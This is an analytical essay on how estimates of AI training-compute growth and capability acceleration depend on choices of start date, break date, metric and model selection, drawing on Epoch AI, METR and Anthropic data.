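| Epoch AI, November 2026 | The five largest language models | Since 2020 | 5.2 months |

The newest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on November 5, 2026, which reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90% interval of four to six times a year, which corresponds to doubling times of 4.6 to 6.0 months. OpenAI's rate of 11.5 times a year is far above this interval.

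Epoch AI gives two growth rates for notable models on the same page. The regression results give 4.7 times a year, which corresponds to the table's doubling time of 5.4 months, but the headline gives 4.4 times, or 5.6 months. Both are faster than the 4.1 times a year that Epoch AI reported in 2024 for the same category. This does not necessarily mean that growth sped up, because Epoch AI has also added models and revised old estimates, including AlphaGo Zero's.

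The newest estimate also depends on its starting year. Training compute for language models grew faster than for other systems until about 2020, when language models caught up with the largest runs in the field. The 2024 analysis estimated that compute for all notable language models had grown 9.5-fold a year since mid-2017, a doubling time of 3.7 months. An analyst who started the series in 2017 instead of 2020 and included smaller language models could therefore have concluded that growth had returned to OpenAI's old rate.

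*Slowdown After 2028* instead measures the speed of the computer systems that train leading models. It estimates that this speed grows about 3.55 times a year from GPT-4's system in 2022 to one planned for 2026. This figure does not contradict Epoch AI's, because compute per model can grow faster than system speed if developers also train for longer.

Recent growth is hard to measure because developers disclose little. Epoch AI's summary, which lists survey data from July 2026, still names Grok 4 from July 2025 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, one in November 2026 would use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth will soon slow because larger projects take longer to complete and investors will want to see returns before paying for the next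 step. Growth could have already slowed over the past year without affecting the fitted trend, because there is no published estimate for a larger run.

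## Dividing compute history into three eras

Sevilla and colleagues, whose paper revised OpenAI's 3.4-month estimate, also divided the history of training compute into three eras: an era before deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), a deep learning era from about 2010, and a large-scale era from late 2015, when some companies began to train models with far more compute than the rest. Strong evidence supports the change around 2010. The large-scale era is much more doubtful, because they decided which models belonged to it based on training compute, the same quantity whose growth they were measuring.

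### The dataset and the eras

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to 2022. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, have experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also needed over 1,000 citations, historical importance, an especially important improvement on earlier results, or a notable practical use.

When a paper did not report its compute, Sevilla and colleagues estimated it from the operations or from the hardware, using OpenAI's two methods. In a summary of the work, they add that they often assumed the chips ran at 10% of their maximum speed, whereas OpenAI had usually assumed 33%. If a paper did not name the chip, they often had to guess it from the year. Because later chips are faster, these guesses add some growth to the series and can slightly affect the growth rate.

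They then left out five systems with unusually low compute, often from newer areas of research such as poker or the card game Hanabi. They kept systems with unusually high compute because they wanted to study the models that pushed the limits. The main results were as follows, with slopes in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year:

| Era | Period | Systems | Compute on the fitted line (FLOP) | Slope | Doubling time | 95% interval |
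|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning | 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 3 × 10⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.2 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| Deep learning, regular-scale models | 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 7 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.6 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Large-scale models | Sept 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 4 × 10²¹ to 8 × 10²³ | 0.4 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The deep learning row seems to combine results from different fits. At 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, compute would grow from 7 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in less than six years, but the row covers twelve. Another table in the paper covers 77 regular-scale systems from 2010 to 2022 and ends at 2 × 10²² FLOP. Its doubling time is almost the same, at 5.6 months, but its interval is much narrower, from 5.1 to 6.2 months. The wide interval in the main table resembles the paper's result for 2010 to 2016 alone.

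At the first boundary, around 2010, the slope of the whole series changes. At the second, in late 2015, a minority of large-scale models start a new line far above the deep learning line, which regular models continue to follow. The gap between the two lines shrinks from about 1,000-fold at the start to about 30-fold in early 2022, which may be why the paper describes it as 10 to 100 times in one place and two to three orders of magnitude in another.

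### How the authors set the boundaries

Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 mainly on historical grounds, and neither boundary came from a search for the best-fitting date. Many accounts begin the deep learning era in 2012, when AlexNet won an image-recognition competition by a wide margin. But researchers had built networks at least as large as AlexNet since the early 2000s and about as deep by 2010, and had trained networks on graphics chips since at least 2006. Leading speech-recognition groups also became convinced of the value of deep learning between 2009 and early 2012. The compute data show no noticeable jump at the transition.

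Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that they first picked out the large-scale models intuitively, by eye, and then looked for a numerical rule to justify the choice. The rule takes the logarithm of a model's compute, subtracts the average for models published within two years of it, and divides by the standard deviation for those models. From 2016 onwards, a model counts as large-scale if the result, called its Z-value, is at least 0.76.

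They also tried several alternatives:

| Choice | Models in the fit | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning starts in 2010 | All before | 19 | 21.3 months | 16.2 to 31.3 |
| | All after | 98 | 5.6 months | 5.0 to 6.2 |
| Deep learning starts in 2012 | All before | 26 | 19.6 months | 15.6 to 25.0 |
| | All after | 91 | 5.7 months | 4.9 to 6.7 |
| One trend from 2016 | All | 79 | 6.7 months | 4.9 to 10.0 |
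| Two trends from 2016, threshold 0.76 | Regular-scale | 63 | 6.0 months | 4.6 to 8.5 |
| | Large-scale | 20 | 10.3 months | 7.6 to 21.9 |
| Two trends from 2016, threshold 0.60 | Regular-scale | 57 | 6.0 months | 4.6 to 8.6 |
| | Large-scale | 26 | 10.7 months | 7.8 to 19.5 |
| Two trends from 2016, threshold 0.54 | Regular-scale | 51 | 6.7 months | 4.9 to 9.9 |
| | Large-scale | 32 | 11.6 months | 8.3 to 22.1 |

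Moving the start of the deep learning era by two years changes the doubling times before the boundary by less than two months and hardly changes those after it. Splitting the models from 2016 onwards into two groups has a larger effect, because it replaces one doubling time of 6.7 months with two, 6.0 and 10.3 months.

The ten-month rate is not very steady, though. Compute doubled every 3.0 months (interval 2.1 to 3.5) across the seven large-scale models up to December 2017, and every 8.7 months (interval 5.4 to 14.6) across the fifteen later ones. The fitted line also drops about 30-fold between the two periods. A single line through both therefore averages a short period of fast growth, a drop and a period of slower growth. Sevilla and colleagues suggest possible causes of slow growth among large-scale models, including the 2020 to 2022 chip shortage, engineering difficulties and limited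 budgets. They also say the slowdown may be noise.

### Testing the change around 2010

With the boundary in 2010, the slope rises from 0.17 to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year. The intervals in the table imply a standard error of about 0.045 for the difference, so the change is more than ten times its standard error. The square of that ratio, about 110, is roughly comparable to an $F$ statistic for a change of slope. The change would easily pass a sup-F test, which allows for a search of every date for the largest change and has a 5% critical value of about 7 in a large sample. If neighbouring errors had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the slopes would be about three times as large, but the statistic would still be over 35.

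A bigger worry is that the older systems are a different kind of sample. There are only 19 of them in 58 years, and even Epoch AI's much larger current database has few early systems. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the database had 3,545 models in June 2026, 215 of them from before 2010, and the early entries came from textbooks and reviews rather than a systematic search. The systems covered in textbooks may not be the ones that used the most compute.

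But differences in selection would have to be enormous to produce the change in slope. On the trend line for all models, compute grew about 60-million-fold from 2010 to early 2022, whereas it would have grown about 100-fold at the earlier rate. To explain this without faster growth, the later selection would have to favour compute-heavy systems about half a million times more strongly at the end of the period than at the start.

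The date of the change is much less certain than the change itself. The two fitted lines cross at around 2009 whether the data is split in 2010 or 2012, so a line that bends without jumping would probably bend close to the authors' date. But with so few early systems, an error of several years would not be surprising.

A large $F$ also doesn't prove that growth changed abruptly. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, a 2024 analysis with about three times as much data, mentions that compute growth may have accelerated smoothly over the long run. If so, growth should have kept accelerating after 2010, but the evidence for that is weak. For notable models from 2010 to 2024, a hyperbolic curve, on which growth keeps accelerating, has a BIC about 3 points worse than a straight line. For models among the ten largest at release, it is 37 points worse. A fairly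 quick change around 2010 therefore seems more likely than continued acceleration, though the early data are too sparse to show whether the change took one year or ten.

### Selecting models by the quantity being fitted

An invented example shows how a label based on compute can produce an apparent new trend when the underlying trend hasn't changed. Four models come out each year, and each year's models use ten times as much compute as the previous year's. The entries are exponents of ten, so 3 means 1,000.

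| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 3 | 4 | 5 | **6** | **7** | **8** |
| Second largest | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Third largest | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Smallest model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Average without the models in bold | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose an analyst labels the largest model of each year "large-scale", starting in year 4. The three models in bold lie exactly on their own line. In year 4, that line is at 10⁶ and the average of the other models is at 10⁴, so a new trend seems to start with 100 times as much compute. But the largest models of years 1 to 3 were just as far above the others, so labelling from year 1 would have made the same trend seem to start then.

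This is called selecting on the outcome. The analyst sorts the models by the measured quantity and then treats the difference between the groups as a finding about that quantity. The sorting guarantees a difference, so testing it for significance is useless. Removing the highest points also makes the remaining models fit their own line more closely. In the real data, R², the share of the variation that the line explains, rises from 0.33 for all models from 2016 onwards to 0.48 without the large-scale ones. R² would rise even if all the models had come from one population.

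A sup-F test cannot correct for this, because the large-scale era depends on both a choice of date and how the authors sorted the models. A better test would simulate many models scattered around a single trend, apply the 0.76 threshold to them, and check whether the real groups differ from the simulated ones.

A rough version of that test gives little support to a separate group. In a single bell-shaped distribution, 22% of values are more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average, and Sevilla and colleagues classed 19 of 79 models, or 24%, as large-scale. Two separate populations should also have a gap between them, so a small change in the threshold should reclassify few models. Lowering it from 0.76 to 0.54 reclassifies 12 of 83, about twice as many as expected from the bell curve. Sevilla and colleagues list 13 systems that could reasonably go in either group, including Megatron-LM,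 DALL-E and OpenAI Five. The doubling times change little with the threshold, but this does not show that there are two groups, because splitting a single rising set of points at any threshold would also give two rising lines.

Another reason the era starts late is that the rule applies only from 2016. When Epoch AI applied the same definition to its larger dataset from 2010 onwards, it obtained a trend of large-scale models covering the whole period to 2024.

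Even if the models do not fall into two groups, the compute used in the largest training runs may still have jumped around 2015. The best evidence comes from record-setting models, which analysts can identify without deciding what counts as large-scale. Compute doubled every 7.2 months among records from 2009 to 2016, and every 7.5 months from 2016 to 2022 if AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are excluded. But the trend line for the first period ends at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the line for the second begins at 1 × 10²¹, over 300 times higher. This gap is several times larger than the scatter of the records around either line. The gap does not depend on AlphaGo alone, because GNMT also set a record in 2016. However, the calculation uses only 16 records, and each record depends on the one before it.

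Sevilla and colleagues also justify the division by arguing that companies started to spend far more on their flagship projects. They cite estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. Such estimates usually start from the amount of compute used, so they are not independent of the compute data. The companies' budget records for these projects, and for comparable ones before 2015, would be independent evidence. The authors acknowledge that without inside knowledge they cannot tell whether the projects continued an existing trend or were a new category, and they call the three-era division one of the more speculative parts of the paper.

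### What later data did to the scheme

The paper's growth rates can be tested on models released after it. The table extrapolates from GPT-3, at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, using both the large-scale rate and the rate for the whole field.

| | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Gemini Ultra (December 2023) | Grok 4 (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 9.9 months (large-scale) | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
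| Doubling every 5.6 months (whole field) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| Epoch AI's estimate | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

The rate for the whole field predicts all three models well. The large-scale rate should have suited models of this size better, but its predictions are too low by a factor of about 7 for GPT-4 and more than 20 for Grok 4. This result depends on the starting point, because if growth is measured from the original estimate for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, compute doubled about every nine months until GPT-4, which is close to the large-scale rate. Epoch AI has since reduced that estimate about 250-fold, which would put AlphaGo Zero roughly 30 times below the large-scale line.

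In 2024 Epoch AI replaced the Z-value rule with its top-ten definition, which it considered simpler and less sensitive to outliers. The new definition reversed the comparison between the largest models and the rest:

| Models | Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale, 2022 definition and data | 2016 to 2022 | 2.3x | 10.0 months |
| Large-scale, 2022 definition, new data | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7x | 6.4 months |
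| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 5.0 months |
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 5.9 months |

Under the old definition the largest models grew more slowly than the field, and under the new one they grew faster. Part of the difference between the first two rows comes from the longer period, but the second and third rows cover the same period and differ only in the definition. The exact number of models matters less, because growth stays between 5.2x and 5.4x a year for any cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20.

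Ranking models by compute is still selection on the outcome. As more models come out each year, the ten largest come from a bigger pool and tend to lie further above the average, which can exaggerate growth. The new rule has the advantage of working the same way at every date, and it does not assume that the leading models are a separate population.

The larger dataset does not show a clear break in late 2015. For all notable models, the BIC is 6 points worse than for a straight line if the line can bend, and 9 points worse if it can also jump. For the ten largest, the best-fitting change is the slowdown around 2018. Epoch AI allowed only one break in each fit, so it could have missed a smaller jump in 2015. *Summary of Scaling AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also describes steep growth in the compute of the largest models for most of the 2010s and slower growth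 at the start of the 2020s. For the largest models, the case for a boundary near 2018 is therefore now stronger than the case for one in 2015.

On its current database page, Epoch AI says the collection grew out of the three-eras paper, but it now uses "large-scale" to mean any model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, a fixed threshold that also appears in some AI regulations. This avoids arguments about which models to include, but it would be a poor basis for estimating growth. In the invented example, keeping only models with at least 10⁵ FLOP gives averages of 5, 5.5, 6 and 6.5 in years 3 to 6. Compute still grows tenfold a year, but among the selected models it seems to grow only about threefold, because smaller models keep crossing the threshold.

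Epoch AI's criteria for notable models have also changed. By June 2026 it had raised the citation threshold from 1,000 to 5,000. A model can also qualify if its training cost more than $1 million or more than 1% as much as the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Few early systems cost that much, so this criterion mostly adds recent models that used a lot of compute. It could make growth since 2010 look faster than it would in a dataset chosen by citations or performance alone.

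The 2010 boundary has lasted better than the 2015 one. Giattino and Samborska's *Training computation of notable AI systems has doubled every 6 months* uses only two eras, with compute doubling about every 21 months before 2010 and roughly every six months afterwards. Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard also omits the large-scale era.

There is little recent data in which to look for a new era. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that half of the models in Our World in Data's chart of training compute have no estimate, including almost all the leading models of the past year. The estimates that do exist can be very rough. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives a 90% range of a factor of 31 in either direction for those that Epoch AI labels speculative. That factor is about the gap between the regular and large-scale lines in early 2022, so an analyst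 who wanted to revive the old division could not reliably tell which group a model with a speculative estimate belonged to.

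## Choices of break date, metric and models in recent capability data

Developers now publish so little about training compute that most recent claims of faster progress depend on capability scores. Analysts of these scores must choose a start date, a break date, a metric and a set of models. In several cases since 2024, one of these choices largely determined the size of the reported speed-up, and sometimes whether there was one.

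### Three start dates for ECI

Epoch AI has started its ECI trends at three different models. Its analysis of the April 2024 bend started at Gopher, and its later comparison of eight curves started at GPT-3.5. Its September 2026 update started at GPT-4, which Epoch AI judged to be the first model in the standard data that really led the field.

The table shows how fast the best score rose from each of these models to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. From GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it rose by 16.6 points a year. These are endpoint rates, which use only the first and last scores. The last two columns instead use lines fitted to all the record-setting models in each period, and the line for the later period has a slope of 15.9.

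| First model | Endpoint rate to April 2024 (points a year) | Speed-up | Fitted slope to April 2024 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (December 2021) | 9.9 | 1.7 times | 8.2 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | 4.2 | 4 times | 3.8 | 4 times |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.4 | 12 times | 1.1 | 14 times |

The later rate is the same in every row, so the differences between rows come entirely from the earlier rate. The best score rose by 14.6 points in the 97 days between Gopher and GPT-3.5. An analyst who starts with GPT-3.5 leaves out only a ninth of the time before April 2024 but almost two-thirds of the progress. Fitting a line instead of using endpoints does not remove this sensitivity to the starting model, because the first models have high leverage.

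Even the choice of model version changes the estimated speed-up. OpenAI updated GPT-4 in June 2023, and the updated version scores 121.9 on ECI, four points below the original. Starting the trend from the updated version gives a growth rate of 6.6 points a year before April 2024 and a speed-up of 2.5 times instead of 12 times. The uncertainty range for either version's score is much wider than four points.

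All of these start dates are defensible, and progress speeds up whichever one is used, so the direction of the change is much better supported than its size. "Nearly doubled" is the smallest of the estimates, and it depends on four models from the winter of 2021 to 2022, whose scores are among the least certain in the series.

### Anthropic's slope ratio and its break dates

Moving the break date can instead change the later slope without changing the earlier one. In April 2026, Anthropic published a slope ratio for its own models in the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. The company used AECI, its own version of ECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It included only the Anthropic models that had raised its best score, and fitted one line before a break and another after it.

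Anthropic tried placing the break at the release of each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with a break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with a break at Claude Opus 4.6.

The second of these later slopes comes from just two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months apart. With only two points, the slope depends heavily on the announcement dates. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later, the slope ratio would have been about 2.9 instead of 4.3. Trying three break dates is also a limited check, because Mythos Preview is the last point in all three fits. If its score is too high, all three ratios are too high.

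Anthropic made two further checks but gave no figures for either. It removed families of benchmarks and groups of models, and found that the slope ratio stayed relatively stable. It also ran a walk-forward analysis, rebuilding the index at each past release date from the data available at the time, to test whether every new model looks like a trend break when it first comes out.

Anthropic was most uncertain about the selection of benchmarks. Most benchmarks in the index were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could measure its level precisely, and another reasonable selection could have raised or lowered its score. Anthropic used the benchmarks it regularly tracks and acknowledged that this is also a selection. Removing some of them shows how much the result depends on the benchmarks in the index, but not how it would change with benchmarks the company had never tracked. Outsiders cannot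 try other selections either. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant's blog post, points out that Anthropic shares AECI scores only as a plot, so readers have to estimate the values from the chart.

Anthropic warned that it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, it released Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic compared both models with a straight-line trend of 13.6 points a year, drawn through its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, within the error bars, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend.

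Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as a sign that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was larger. If so, its score was closer to a level shift, available to anyone willing to run a larger model, than to a lasting change in slope. But the evidence for this is limited, because Anthropic must have developed the two models at about the same time, and Opus 4.7 could hardly have benefited from any speedup in research from Mythos Preview.

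Opus 4.7 also shows a drawback of using only record-setting models. Because it scored lower than Mythos Preview, it did not count toward the slope ratio. Anthropic would have reported the same ratio whether Opus 4.7 was on the old line or four points above it, though those results would have had very different implications. The company has continued to report an AECI trajectory, including in its system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. Reporting at every release at least prevents it from publishing the figure only when a model does surprisingly well.

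### Two measures from the same TasteVal runs

In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn found either a clear trend break or no significant break in the same experiment, depending on the metric. Their experiment used TasteVal, which tests how well a model designs machine-learning experiments and learns from the results. The model proposes experiments on one of eight research problems, and a second AI system, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing time on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, usually with six attempts per problem, and compared them with the best human expert on each problem.

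They scored every attempt in two ways:

- The compute multiplier measures how quickly the model reaches a given result. If an expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2.
- The performance multiplier measures how good the final result is, however long it took. A weak starting solution counts as 0 and the expert's final result as 1.

They ran a Chow scan to look for a break. For each model release date that left at least three models on either side, they fitted separate lines to the logarithms before and after it, and they kept the date with the largest $F$. They repeated the scan on 3,000 artificial series without a break, built by resampling the residuals of a single straight line. The p-values therefore account for the search over dates.

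| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Date with the largest $F$ | December 11, 2025 | December 11, 2025 |
| Largest $F$ | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| Bootstrap p-value | below 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Doubling time before the break | 14.0 months (6.6 to 54) | 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8) for the whole period |
| Doubling time after the break | 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0) | |

The break date is the release of GPT-5.2, which had multipliers of 0.28 for compute and 0.70 for performance. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model in the test, had multipliers of 2.30 and 1.14. Between the two models, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, while the performance multiplier rose by only about 60%.

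The two results are compatible because the measures use different scales. When further improvements are hard to find, a model that does slightly better than another may reach the weaker one's final score in a fraction of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the experts' final results almost exactly, with a performance multiplier of 1.01. Opus 5.5 did only 13% better on that measure, but its compute multiplier was 2.7 times as high. A steady improvement in results around the expert level can therefore look like an acceleration in speed.

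Forking paths alone could not easily have produced the break in the compute multiplier. Picking the more striking of two metrics at most doubles the p-value, which would still be below 0.002. Jaffe and Sherburn also repeated the scan on resampled data under a range of alternative settings. At least 91% of the samples showed a break under every setting except leaving out the two newest models, which lowered the share to 82%. Requiring the two lines to meet gave a doubling time of 2.5 months after the break, much like the main estimate.

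The exact date is less certain. The estimated break fell on December 11 in 48% of the resampled datasets and on the release date of GPT-5.4, three months later, in another 20%. Only six of the 17 models in the fit were released before GPT-5.2, so the interval for the earlier doubling time is wide. The test also treats the models' deviations from the line as independent, though many of the models come from the same two companies and were released within weeks of one another.

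The result for the performance multiplier does not show that growth stayed constant, because a test with 17 models could easily miss a moderate change. The largest $F$ also fell on the same date as for the compute multiplier. The more cautious conclusion is that models have become much quicker at reaching expert-level results, but there is no clear evidence that their best results are improving faster than before.

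The right measure depends on the question. Jaffe and Sherburn prefer the compute multiplier because forecasts of AI progress often treat better experimental design as equivalent to more computing power. In what they call a naive extrapolation, they put their faster rate into one such forecast, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. A forecaster who relied on the performance multiplier would have found no significant acceleration to include.

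### METR's doubling times on old and new tasks

METR's estimate of the doubling time for time horizons fell from about seven months in the original March 2025 paper to 131 days, or just over four months, in January 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, describes growth as about tenfold a year, up from about threefold a year before 2024. But between the two doubling-time estimates, new models had come out, METR had changed the period it fitted the line to, and it had moved to a new set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1.

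Epoch AI's table of horizons on the old tasks makes it possible to separate the first two. The doubling times below come from lines fitted to the record-setting models in that table, so the tasks are the same throughout:

| First model in the fit | Up to o3 (April 2025) | Up to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 196 days | 173 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 131 days | 140 days |

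Starting in June 2024 instead of March 2023 shortens the doubling time by 33 to 65 days. Adding the five records set after o3 shortens it by 23 days in the first row but lengthens it by 9 in the second, so including these newer models does not consistently make growth look faster. The estimate of 131 days comes from only six models, and its 95% interval runs from 102 to 182 days even if the errors are independent. In April 2025, someone who chose the June 2024 start date could have reported a doubling time of four months without any of the later models or tasks.

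The effect of the new tasks is clearest in two models that METR tested on both sets. On the old tasks, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo had a time horizon of 8.6 minutes, and Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. On the new tasks, GPT-4 Turbo's horizon fell to about 4 minutes and Opus 4.5's rose to 5 hours and 20 minutes. The implied doubling time between them fell from 147 days to about 118, although the models and their release dates were the same. This 20% reduction is nearly the same as the drop from 165 days to 131 that METR found when it compared the two task sets over the period since 2023.

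The new estimates may well be better, since METR removed flawed tasks and added longer ones, and the old set had few tasks long enough to challenge Opus 4.5. But the difference between the original seven-month doubling time and the new four-month one partly reflects revisions to the horizons of older models, and a revised horizon for a 2023 model is not evidence of faster progress in 2026. To see whether growth has changed, an analyst should measure both periods with the same tasks.

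The forum post predicted that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. There was no sign of this by November 2026, when METR's figures implied a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is also almost exactly tenfold a year. But METR had changed its tasks again, so the agreement with January's figure is not strong evidence that the rate stayed constant.

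### ECI after 2025

Epoch AI's September 2026 update gives separate slopes for two groups of models, 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones. These look similar to the slopes on either side of the April 2024 bend, but they don't confirm it, because they compare groups of models rather than periods. The non-reasoning line runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so almost half of it comes after the bend.

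Progress among the non-reasoning models also sped up at the bend in the spring of 2024. Their best score rose by only 1.3 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, then by 11.3 points a year from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.5. Their average of 6 points a year doesn't show this change. The later rate is not far below the reasoning models' 14 points a year.

This weakens the case for reasoning as the main cause of the 2024 acceleration but does not rule it out. Developers may have used reasoning models to produce training data for other models, which would have spread the benefits. Like the start dates above, the slow early rate depends on GPT-4's uncertain score. Epoch AI's range for that score, 121 to 130, is wide enough to allow an early rate of more than 6 points a year.

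Newer models provide a cleaner test, and they show that the faster rate has lasted. The best score rose at a rate of 17 points a year from Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The size of the speed-up is still as uncertain as before, because it also depends on how slow progress was before April 2024, which the new data cannot show.

This progress looked steadier if the analyst counts OpenAI's "Pro" models, which cost more to run and score higher than the standard versions. Fable 5 beat the previous record by less than a point if they are included but by almost four points if they are excluded, and the larger gap could have looked like a sudden jump. Including the Pro models changes the timing of the records much more than the overall slope.

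Epoch AI also published a forecast with its September trend, projecting a best score of 168.0 for November 12, 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. GPT-6 Astra held the record until early November with a score of 169, close to the centre of that range. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, just below the upper limit.

The record rose at a rate of 27 points a year between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, which an analyst writing in November could have reported as another acceleration. That rate comes from two models five months apart, and the second attracted attention because it scored so high. Adding Fable 5.2 to the 13 models in Epoch AI's reasoning trend raises the slope from 14.2 to about 15.6 points a year, which returns it to the estimate from a year earlier. One striking release is therefore not enough to establish a new break.

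### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The case for a more recent acceleration is stronger for Anthropic than for the industry as a whole. METR published its assessment of the company on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and AI use. They estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

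When METR also varied its analytical choices, the ratios ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. That range is somewhat wider than the confidence interval and extends much closer to 1, so the choice of method added uncertainty that the interval does not cover. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

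When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check by developer. The table gives endpoint rates, in points a year, for each company's best model from spring 2024 to the company's last record in the August 2026 data. Each company appears twice, once for each of two possible dividing points near October 2025.

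| Developer | Dividing point | Rate before | Rate after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 12.9 | 22.4 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 13.5 | 23.2 | 1.7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 16.9 | 16.5 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 15.2 | 21.1 | 1.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 17.6 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
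| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 17.1 | 5.5 | 0.3 |

Anthropic's ratio is the same with either dividing point. Extending its series to Fable 5.2 in November raises the ratio to 1.9, the same as METR's estimate from internal data. The agreement is reassuring because outsiders can check the public scores. However, the two indices share many benchmarks, and the November score comes from a later version of ECI.

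OpenAI's result depends on the dividing point. GPT-5 Pro came out two months after GPT-5 and scored only 0.3 points higher. Moving the dividing point from GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro shifts those two slow months from the later period to the earlier one, which is enough to turn no change into a 40% speed-up. Google DeepMind's figures mostly reflect its release schedule. It released no new Pro model in the last six months of these data, so its latest record is held by Gemini 3.7 Flash, from its smaller, cheaper line. A single company's trend can change because the company changes which sizes of model it releases.

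The same problem affects Anthropic, in the other direction. Fable 5 belongs to the larger class of models that Anthropic introduced with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's Opus models alone rose from 150.0 in November 2025 to 161.6 in July 2026, or 17.5 points a year, so leaving out the larger class reduces the speed-up from 1.7 to about 1.3. Whether to leave it out depends on the question. Customers can use the larger models, so they count as progress in what AI can do, but some of that progress came from building bigger models rather than from faster research. The forum commenter dprkay allowed for a jump when the Mythos models arrived and also found a smaller speed-up, with a slope ratio of 1.63 compared with METR's 1.9.

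Published summaries also describe the baseline differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and Bot Mutiny both give it as March 2024 to October 2025. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares the past year with the previous twelve months, while Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) uses the pace a year ago. The difference hardly matters here, because on the public index Anthropic's best score rose by 13.5 points a year from October 2024 to September 2025, compared with 12.9 over the longer baseline.

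A more important baseline is in Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. As Cotra describes it, the company reaches the threshold when its progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already, while Anthropic had said only that it might do so imminently.

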